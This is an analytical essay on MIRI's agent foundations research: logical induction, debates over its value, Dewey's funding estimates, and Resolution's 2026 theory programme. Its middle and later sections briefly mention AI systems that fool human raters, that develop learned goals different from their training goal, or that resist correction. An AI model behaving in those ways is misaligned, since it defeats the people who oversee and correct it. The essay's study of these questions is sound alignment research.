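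"Logical Induction" proposes a single requirement, explained in terms of a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process publishes theorems, which gradually settle what the shares are worth.

A trader is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell on day n, given the prices. The choice must be computable in polynomial time, which means within a limit such as n² or n³ steps. A trader's possible profits and losses are its results under every way the unsettled sentences could turn out that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit.

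A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, adds that the definition does not depend crucially on the choice of polynomial time as the standard of efficiency.

Distant digits of π illustrate the requirement. The sentence for day n is "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7". A trader can write this sentence quickly, but with known methods, finding the digit takes roughly ten times as much work each day as the day before, so the trader soon lacks the time to do it. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7s, with no pattern that a fast strategy could use.

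Suppose the market always prices these sentences at 50 cents. A trader can sell a share each time, pay out $1 on a tenth of them, and make 40 cents per share on average. To limit the risk, it waits for theorems to settle its earlier bets before it makes more. If the price were always 2 cents, a trader could buy instead and make 8 cents per share on average. Only prices close to 10 cents give a trader nothing to exploit. A logical inductor therefore learns to assign a probability of about 10% long before it can calculate the digits.

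### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists. In outline, for any trader there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading, because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the efficient traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and set the prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain.

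They designed this algorithm to meet only two of the 17 properties. It had to be computable and impossible for efficient traders to exploit. They then proved that versions of ten more properties follow. For example, the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns patterns among mathematical facts faster than it can prove the facts one by one.

The reasoner can also handle questions about itself. One example is the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that traders who have to act gradually cannot profit from the difference.

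This result is impressive by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with the classical defence of probability theory, which derives many good properties from the rule that nobody should be able to sell a reasoner a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That rule is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can win just by knowing a theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Their version protects the reasoner only against bookmakers who also have limited time.

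The algorithm cannot have all 17 properties. One property it lacks is that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as it sees more and more examples and no exceptions. Suppose every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but no proof exists. A logical inductor could check even numbers forever without approaching certainty, because it avoids extreme beliefs about anything that nobody can prove or disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can have the missing property and also become logically consistent in the limit.

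This partly answers Strawson. If people's informal demands conflict, no exact concept can satisfy all of them, and someone has to choose which to give up. The theorem showed that a choice was necessary, but not that this choice was the right one.

The logical induction algorithm also makes no attempt to run efficiently or to select which questions are worth thinking about. It is also unclear how well it handles questions about impossible situations. Mathematicians can say sensibly what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, although in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. A program faces much the same problem when it must work out what would happen if it took the $10, even though its code makes it take the $5. Logical induction therefore did not by itself solve the problem with counterfactuals that had held up MIRI's designs.

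Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of its good properties hold only in the limit or after an unspecified and probably enormous amount of time.

### The 2018 debate over what the result is for

If nobody will run the algorithm, it has to be useful in some other way. LessWrong readers discussed this in April 2018 under the post *My take on agent foundations*, which the site's *Meta-Philosophy* index lists under the username zhukeepa. The author had not consulted MIRI and did not claim to represent its views.

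In the post, zhukeepa describes MIRI's researchers as writing specifications. They would define exactly what it means for a system to reason well, and other people could then try to prove that a particular system meets the definition. The system could be a neural network that nobody can read, because people can sometimes prove things about a process without understanding its parts. Zhukeepa rejects the idea that MIRI wanted to assemble an AGI from a decision theory module, a logical induction module and so on, a plan zhukeepa thought was doomed.

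This makes the criterion more important than the algorithm. The algorithm shows that a reasoner can satisfy the criterion, which nobody could show for many other lists of desirable properties. zhukeepa expected that an aligned AGI would satisfy the criterion too, but would look very different inside. The post also claims that a reasoner avoids permanent "epistemic pits", mistakes it never gets out of, if and only if it meets the criterion. The argument is that if a reasoner repeats a mistake forever, some trader can make money from it forever.

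One commenter agreed that MIRI wanted conceptual clarity but denied that formal verification was an important motive. The commenter saw logical induction as a step towards knowing what good reasoning is, so that developers are not "flying blind" when they build a system that reasons. The commenter compared this to orbital mechanics, which may help engineers verify a rocket's parts but mainly helps them know what they are doing in the first place.

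The commenter supported this with an earlier reply by Soares to Daniel Dewey, who had summarised MIRI's reasons for the work. Soares worried about choices that seem small early in a design but later make the system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that run past the end of the text are still a major source of security holes. Soares did not think that an AGI's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe before it was worth running.

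Rice and Manheim quote two other statements from MIRI that match this commenter's view. Soares wrote in 2017 that he expected the research to help "in a gestalt way" with many known failures and perhaps with unknown ones. Bensinger explained MIRI's work on decision theory in 2018 by pointing to gaps in the current understanding of what high-quality reasoning is.

Another commenter objected to zhukeepa's description of MIRI's work as formalising "metaphilosophical competence", a term that would normally mean the ability to work out how to reason about philosophy. The commenter thought MIRI was doing philosophy itself, on topics such as decision theory, to make reasoning more rational in general, and that even if MIRI solved every open problem on its agenda, it would still not know how to build an AI that was good at philosophy.

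In reply, zhukeepa suggested that there is no sharp line between rationality and skill at philosophy. On this view, philosophy is like science with very sparse and noisy data. People's intuitions about a concept are the data, and a proposed definition is a hypothesis meant to fit them. The 17 properties were data about logical uncertainty, and the criterion fitted most of them. A sufficiently rational AGI would therefore find philosophy much like any other science, and zhukeepa could not imagine it getting badly confused about theology.

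The commenter was not convinced. People have different intuitions, and having good ones seems to be part of being good at philosophy, but rationality does not obviously provide them. Any philosophical theory can also be challenged on its assumptions, because there is no general agreement on foundations. And knowing what is rational does not make a system act on it. The commenter imagined a robot built to attack anything blue, with a philosophy module connected only to its loudspeaker. The robot might explain rationality perfectly and still attack blue things.

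### Which reading the theorem supports

The theorem gives zhukeepa an exact criterion and a proof that a program can meet it. But the criterion is a weak specification because it only concerns behaviour in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes finitely many of its prices. A reasoner could therefore give absurd answers for the first trillion days and still meet the criterion, so no finite test can show whether a system meets it.

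Developers would need a proof about the system's design. Such a proof may exist for a particular program, as it does for the algorithm in the paper. However, Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no general procedure can settle questions of this kind for every program. Even with a proof, developers would not know when the good behaviour begins. They would need a guarantee that covers the period when people use the system, and the theorem does not provide one.

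The claim about epistemic pits also depends on how a pit is defined. It is true if a pit is a mistake that some efficient trader could exploit forever. This definition is an explication in Carnap's sense, and it leaves out mistakes that only a much slower trader could detect.

It also leaves out most philosophical mistakes. The market works because theorems eventually settle many of the bets. If no theorem ever settles a sentence, the criterion requires its price to stay away from 0 and 1 and to fit the prices of related sentences, but otherwise leaves the price largely open. No published theorem will settle whether an insect's suffering matters. Developers could use human intuitions as the data, as zhukeepa's analogy suggests, but they would first have to decide whose intuitions count. Garrabrant and colleagues made such a decision when they chose which properties to demand and which to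 give up. Their algorithm cannot make these choices, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a logical inductor to be good at philosophy.

The theorem best supports the idea that logical induction is a clue to what good reasoning is. Before 2016, researchers had a long list of attractive properties but did not know how many of them one computable reasoner could have. They now know that it can have many of them, and that these follow from one principle about bets. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. No theorem could show whether this knowledge will keep developers from building AI systems they don't understand.

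Bensinger and David Manheim later discussed the value of such theories in comments on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020). Bensinger expected mathematics to improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning and to show that some of their concepts were wrong. Manheim argued that a precise theory is valuable because people can work out how much accuracy they lose when they depart from it. Economists know that the model of the perfectly rational agent is false, but they keep it partly because they can begin to estimate how false it is. Logical induction does not yet offer this advantage, because nobody knows how to measure how far a reasoner with a fixed amount of time falls short of a logical inductor.

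## Whether the theory would arrive in time and apply to neural networks

Logical induction is one of the strongest results of MIRI's programme, yet nobody can use it to predict or improve a real AI system. Critics have long expected the programme to end this way, with theories that come too late or describe the wrong kind of machine. When Shimi told Bensinger in 2021 that few people still hoped to solve alignment by formalising the philosophy behind it, he gave three reasons:

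- Some people doubt that anyone can formalise the relevant ideas as exactly as the plan requires.
- If AGI arrives soon, researchers will not have time to finish.
- If AGI is prosaic, people will need to align neural networks, and a perfectly aligned design written from scratch will not help them.

Shimi linked the doubts about whether the theory would arrive in time and whether it would apply to neural networks. If developers can reach AGI by improving existing methods, they will probably do so before theorists finish. The doubt about whether an exact theory of reasoning is possible is independent of both, because if there is no such theory, extra time will not help anyone find one.

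The field's loss of interest is weak evidence for any of these reasons. Shimi noted that when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, MIRI was almost the whole field of alignment. By 2021 applied research had far more people, papers and prestige. But applied researchers can use skills that universities teach, and machine-learning conferences will publish their work. These advantages would have drawn people away from theory even if theory had been more promising.

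### Whether reasoning has an exact theory

Richard Ngo gave the best-known statement of the doubt that such a theory is possible in 2018, when he compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. For example, a thick coat that helps an animal in the Arctic would harm it in a desert.

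Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, and he called the opposite view "realism about rationality". People who hold that view tend to believe, for example, that there is an ideal decision theory, or that any body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo did not claim that all such ideas are false, and he mainly wanted to explain his position rather than prove it. His main evidence was that all observed intelligence, in people, animals and neural networks, is messy. People can cope with problems that evolution never prepared them for, but this need not mean that intelligence has a simple core. An animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that does not make fitness any easier to formalise.

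Ngo traced the idea to a conversation about ethics in which he had said that his moral intuitions might contradict one another and that he could live with this. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food, where a person may want consistent preferences but not enough to give any of them up. A formal goal like Christiano's depends on a person's reflections settling, which may never happen if Ngo was right.

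One reader answered with a story about astronomy. Centuries ago, one group says that planets must move in circles, because they must follow a simple rule and the circle is the simplest shape. Another group says that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will eventually find the answer, because the sceptics have no reason to keep searching. Ngo accepted this for planets, but asked the reader to imagine the same argument among sociologists who study happiness, or investors who want to know why some companies succeed. In those fields, people who experiment can make progress without a simple rule, while those who look for one may spend years refining elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

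Neither analogy shows which kind of subject intelligence is. Ngo's doubt would also weaken the case for some research more than for the rest, because among the cases Rice and Manheim distinguished, precise specification and prediction need an exact theory, but deconfusion does not. Demski, who does not believe in a "true rationality" himself, suspected that becoming a thorough sceptic about rationality would not much change how important he thought MIRI's research was.

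Ngo says his position has since shifted dramatically, and that he now accepts something very close to the realism he once criticised. In 2026 he accepted a job doing agent foundations research at Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory. He says in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that a major attraction was its willingness to take seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence are still to be discovered. Resolution later withdrew the offer over a matter unrelated to the theory. Ngo now thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence about economies and societies can improve work on alignment. His change of mind does not refute the comparison with fitness, but if he is right about scale, researchers can test a theory of agency on companies and governments without waiting for a superintelligence.

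### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey assessed HRAD in 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and had to advise on how much of it to fund. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed argument for the research, but fell back on a simple one. The simple argument was that people may be unable to intervene once an AI is capable enough, and even minor design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers will make many mistakes if they have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason, so they need one before they build the system.

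Dewey agreed with much of this, including most of MIRI's complaints about Solomonoff induction and other existing theories. He doubted that HRAD would supply the missing account, and he put rough numbers on his doubts:

| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| HRAD's theories will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
| Mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | 20% |
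| Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising | 75% |
| Mature HRAD research would significantly help, once other research is taken into account | 10% |

Dewey's main reason was the lack of precedents. HRAD aimed at a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning, and he knew of no case where anyone had used such axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI promised much more than inspiration. He also thought that a theory could be true of a system and still be no help. A neural network that learns to predict its next input may in some sense approximate Solomonoff induction, but someone who knows this may still have no idea how the network works or when it will fail.

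Dewey also gave weight to the views of other AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviewers and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers saw little potential in the work compared with other safety research. Dewey considered whether MIRI was merely bad at explaining itself. He believed this had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's decision theory had won few supporters although he thought it was a significant advance. But the reviewers had understood the papers, and some found one of them impressive. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it.

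Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He borrowed Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed or manipulated. If it started with a roughly correct picture of what people want, it would ask them what to do, and their answers would improve the picture. Christiano compared this to landing anywhere in a large crater and sliding towards the middle. If the approach did need a better theory of reasoning, Dewey expected failures in weaker systems to reveal this in time for researchers to respond, though he accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

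Soares replied that the usefulness of Bayes's and Pearl's work in AI suggests that the subject does allow basic theory. He was not surprised that AIXI had little influence, because it combined ideas that the field already used. If a careful team's design had a serious flaw, he expected that the system would most likely just fail, or be misaligned in an obvious way that the team could not fix in a reasonable time. On this account, theory is valuable partly because it saves time when a team is stuck and its competitors are not.

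Despite his low estimate, Dewey wanted Open Philanthropy to support some HRAD research, since few other funders would. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his assessment, includes a similar argument that the field should hold a portfolio of approaches, and that MIRI's work is worth funding because it relies on assumptions no other group is exploring. A 10% chance of significant help can justify a small team, but it does not support MIRI's belief that other research could not make up for a lack of progress on HRAD.

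Dewey said that attempts to apply complete theories of this kind to existing AI systems would be most likely to raise his confidence. So far, his doubts have proved right. Nine years later, the founders of Resolution, who favour theory, wrote that none of the nonprofits working on it had yet affected how deep learning works in the largest models.

### Choosing which kind of AI to build

Bensinger's reply to Shimi makes more sense alongside a strategy MIRI had published earlier, which reasons backwards from a good future. People will need time to decide what long-term future they want, without the danger that somebody builds a catastrophic AI in the meantime. MIRI thought a limited AI, able to carry out a few engineering tasks safely, could help end that danger. Its builders would have to know what problem each part of it was working on, so they would need a design that people can understand.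 MIRI hoped its research would help developers choose one.

MIRI's theory did not have to describe neural networks, because it was meant to help developers find a design that was easier to understand. Bensinger doubted that people who were still confused about decision theory could find such a design efficiently. He also considered prosaic alignment "super doomed", so he did not fault a research programme for offering little to people attempting it.

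He asserted this verdict on prosaic alignment in the exchange with Shimi without arguing for it. Even if he is right, the strategy works only if the leading developers take the advice. Developers have kept building larger neural networks, and MIRI itself doubted that anyone could align most kinds of AI afterwards without delays of many years. If prosaic alignment is hopeless, the future is more dangerous, but a theory of other designs is no more useful to people building neural networks.

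The strategy also reduced the philosophy that people would have to finish in time, because a limited AI does not need a complete account of human values and researchers could postpone that problem. Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the limited task is easier. The instruction "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" leaves a lot unspecified in the word "undesirable". What a given agent wants might have a fairly short mathematical definition, in which case it could be easier to specify.

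Yudkowsky answered that this would be true if people were like an AI that wants only paperclips and knows what paperclips are. In reality, developers would have to work out what people want in situations that nobody has experienced, using data from much weaker systems and from human raters whom an AI can fool. Bensinger added that, even if Kosoy is right about which problem is easier in principle, he could not see anyone completing the ambitious version within months or a few years of learning how to build AGI, when other developers would be close behind.

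### What MIRI produced and how it judged the results

Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the results that he and his colleagues want to build on. Besides logical induction and Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, the list includes functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were settling what every copy of its reasoning will do, and reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that let idealised agents reason about each other without an endless regress. Two other entries, corrigibility and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, are mainly clear statements of a problem. Some of the work on the list came from outside MIRI's staff, and none of it is a design for an aligned AI.

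*Risks from Learned Optimization* is the clearest example of work in this tradition that deals directly with trained networks. It explains how a network trained for one goal might itself become an optimiser with a different goal. This supports the case for deconfusion, because people who work on neural networks can use the distinction between the two goals without a complete theory of agency.

MIRI began to spread its efforts more widely in 2017. According to Bensinger, the biggest reason was that its researchers had come to expect AGI sooner. They still thought progress on agent foundations would be useful, but they now thought they were more likely to run out of time before finishing the core of it. When Soares wrote in 2020 that MIRI's research had "largely failed", he was judging the new work that began in 2017, not the older theory.

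Bensinger later reported a broader judgement, although he warned that his colleagues had not checked his wording. Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past efforts at alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus. He said they thought the work was producing results, but too slowly to affect whether humanity survives. MIRI gave a similar reason when the agent foundations team left in 2024. Its leaders' statements therefore mostly support Shimi's worry about time, and are much weaker evidence about whether the theory exists.

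### Taylor's verdict

Jessica Taylor went further in 2024, writing that with the team gone, MIRI's agenda was "unambiguously a failed project". She said the researchers had made some progress, such as logical induction, but had not come close to completing the set of theories they wanted. She had expected failure since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive. She noted that Wei Dai and Michael Vassar had doubted even earlier that a small technical team could complete the philosophy.

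Taylor offers several explanations. One is that Yudkowsky's starting ideas were mostly right, but hiring mathematicians and computer scientists to complete them was the wrong strategy. Another is that the starting ideas were wrong and researchers need a different philosophy. The writer David Chapman argues more generally that no formal system can cover everything. People always need informal judgement to decide when a system applies and when to change it, and he does not think anyone can formalise that judgement either. Taylor agrees that this describes the present situation, but does not conclude that it must always be true. She suggests that better concepts of agency might come from people who experiment with deep learning systems.

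A reader of Taylor's post objected that a method cannot fail at something nobody tried to do with it. As far as the reader could tell, MIRI had used executable philosophy only on problems that stood in the way of Friendly AI, never systematically on philosophy at large. Taylor answered that the problems MIRI chose were philosophical too, and that very few people were still working on them. Some of the problems might be solved in a few decades, but many of the researchers expected superintelligence before then.

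The objection is correct about philosophy at large, but the method still failed on the problems that MIRI chose. Other readers defended it better. They argued that about ten people had worked for about ten years on questions that have occupied thinkers for much longer. Nobody would have dismissed the search for a theory of infinity because ten mathematicians in 1700 had not found one.

This defence is limited, though, because Yudkowsky himself wanted adequate answers within years or decades. Ten years is too short to show that the method can't provide them in that time, but its leaders had stopped expecting it to succeed in the time they thought they had.

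To show that the aim itself was wrong, a critic would need different evidence, such as a proof that no theory can have the properties researchers want, or a finished theory that turned out to be useless in practice. Dewey treats AIXI as such a theory, while Soares thinks it merely repackaged older insights. A safe superintelligence built without this kind of theory would also be evidence, but nobody has built one. One of Taylor's readers thinks there is already enough evidence. He says the project relied too much on reasoning from bare premises, without experiments, and never worked out how to scale an idealised reasoner down to a realistic one. His criticism explains the slow progress well, but it concerns the method, so a researcher could accept it and keep the aim.

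### The demand for experiments

Theorists and their critics argued about this complaint again in August 2025. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair, who runs a small research group called Dovetail, says that agent foundations works like neither science nor mathematics. Scientists look for a theory that fits their observations and then test its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and the theorems do not have to be about anything real. Altair wants his mathematics to be about real agents, but he finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help him, and being asked for one feels to him like being asked why he has not soldered together a prototype.

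Altair's reason is that powerful agents do not exist yet, and that people already have plenty of information about agents but do not understand it. He compares his work to Alan Turing's theory of computation. Turing had much experience with computing, but Altair doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper. People also devised general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they could build quantum computers.

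The highest-rated comment on the post is a long attack by an anonymous reader, who argues that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against the world. Using mathematics does not remove the need for these checks, because a theorem can be correct and still describe nothing that matters. Scientists remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that did not. Computation may have been an unusually easy idea to formalise, so success there is weak evidence that agency can be formalised too.

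The reader also points out that Altair has agents to study, since language models are somewhat agentic and easy to experiment on, and people are agents too. If his theory doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous AI. Soares himself has predicted that the first artificial minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If he is right, a theory that covers only neat agents would not cover the systems people most need to understand.

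Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal, and added that scientists forget most experiments too. The critic replied that these ideas became reliable knowledge only after other people had tested them. Both claims are true and compatible, since Schrödinger reached his idea without a laboratory and biologists later needed extensive laboratory work to confirm it.

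Altair's position is less extreme than the critic suggests. When someone compared agent foundations to string theory, he answered that he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The person asked to see some of these predictions, which seems like the right request. A theorist may reasonably work for years without experiments, but until a prediction exists, nobody else can tell whether evidence could eventually support the work or has no bearing on it.

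### Theory and trained networks in 2026

Funding has recently returned to alignment theory. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its £27 million Alignment Project and chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. In June 2026, members of the institute's alignment team joined a theory group called Timaeus to launch Resolution, at first under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of Resolution's grant is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and Resolution's computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, where Dewey wrote his assessment.

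Resolution then hired several of MIRI's former researchers. Its agent foundations team consists of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen says they will continue in the spirit of the old team. They are studying how minds form concepts and when one agent can trust another, and are seeking better foundations for game theory. The programme that MIRI closed therefore continues at another organisation with better funding, but this shows only that some researchers and a large donor still think it worth trying.

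Most of Resolution's plans, unlike MIRI's, start from neural networks. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, which studies how the shape of a learning problem affects what a network learns. One of its tools is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes the region around a trained network's parameters where the error rises by less than a small amount, ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region usually shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ.

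Suppose a network has only two parameters, and moving them by a and b from their trained values raises the error by a² + b². The acceptable settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the second parameter has no effect, the error rises by a² alone and the acceptable settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A lower λ means the network's solution is simpler, in the sense that it depends on fewer exact settings.

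Two networks with the same design can reach equally low error in different ways. One may memorise its examples while another learns a general rule. UK AISI suggests tracking λ along with the error during training to tell such solutions apart. Resolution says that Timaeus's research has connected pure theory to practical uses in models with billions of parameters.

Singular learning theory thus shows that exact mathematics can apply to trained networks, which weakens any general claim that theory does not apply to prosaic AI. It supports HRAD less, because it grew out of statistics rather than questions about ideal agents, and because λ measures how complex a network's solution is, not what goals the network has.

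Resolution also hopes to prove that certain training methods would make unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare, given enough data and training. One candidate is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge. Researchers might prove that honesty is the best strategy in such a game, but the proof is useless if practical training never leads the AIs to that strategy. Resolution expects to prove its guarantees only under assumptions that real networks may not meet, and does not aim to prove them for neural networks. Its researchers would then try to make actual training meet the assumptions as closely as possible. They face the difficulty Dewey described in 2017, that nobody knows how much of a guarantee still holds when its assumptions are only approximately met.

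### Whether AI can do the mathematics

AI systems that do the theorists' work might weaken the argument about time. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* that it had run an internal model on ten research-level mathematical problems, and acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August, it had found a way around much of this difficulty. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results whose arguments came from an AI model, along with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

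The SiliconANGLE report *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* said the problems had been open for at least a decade. The Lean files contained a proof of every step. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them. In September, the Axios overview *AI is changing math* described further results from OpenAI's new model and similar advances at Anthropic and Google.

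Shimi's 2021 argument assumed that people would have to do the mathematics at human speed, so these results are a reason to revise it. But most of them answer questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly. Some concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, and everyone who works on these agrees about what would count as a solution. Researchers in agent foundations often do not know which question to ask, and Soares called a precise statement of the alignment problem "half the battle".

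Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot check that the definitions capture the intended concepts. An AI could have proved many theorems about Shimi's faulty measure of goal-directedness, and Lean would have accepted the proofs without detecting the fault in the measure.

AI systems can still help people choose definitions. They could propose many candidates, search for cases where each gives an absurd answer, and prove that certain requirements conflict. For instance, an AI might have discovered much sooner which of the properties Garrabrant and colleagues wanted in a reasoner were compatible. People would still have to choose among those properties. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are not yet as good at this as the best human researchers. They plan to rely on experienced people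 for it and are not confident that automation will work in time.

Faster theory also helps only if AI development speeds up by less. Suppose a theory would take 30 years at the present speed and superintelligence would take 10. If automation makes theorists a times faster and AI developers b times faster, the theory comes first only if a is more than three times b. An AI that speeds up both kinds of research equally leaves the order unchanged. Ngo worries that Resolution could make matters worse, because an automated alignment researcher is so similar to one that makes AI more powerful. Gillen had the same concern before he joined, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid work that improves AI in general.

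There may be very little time to develop the theory. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him. Gillen thinks his team's research on agent foundations, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he does not know how much AI will speed up that research. He therefore considers it more important to delay or stop the race to build superintelligence than to do technical research, including his own.
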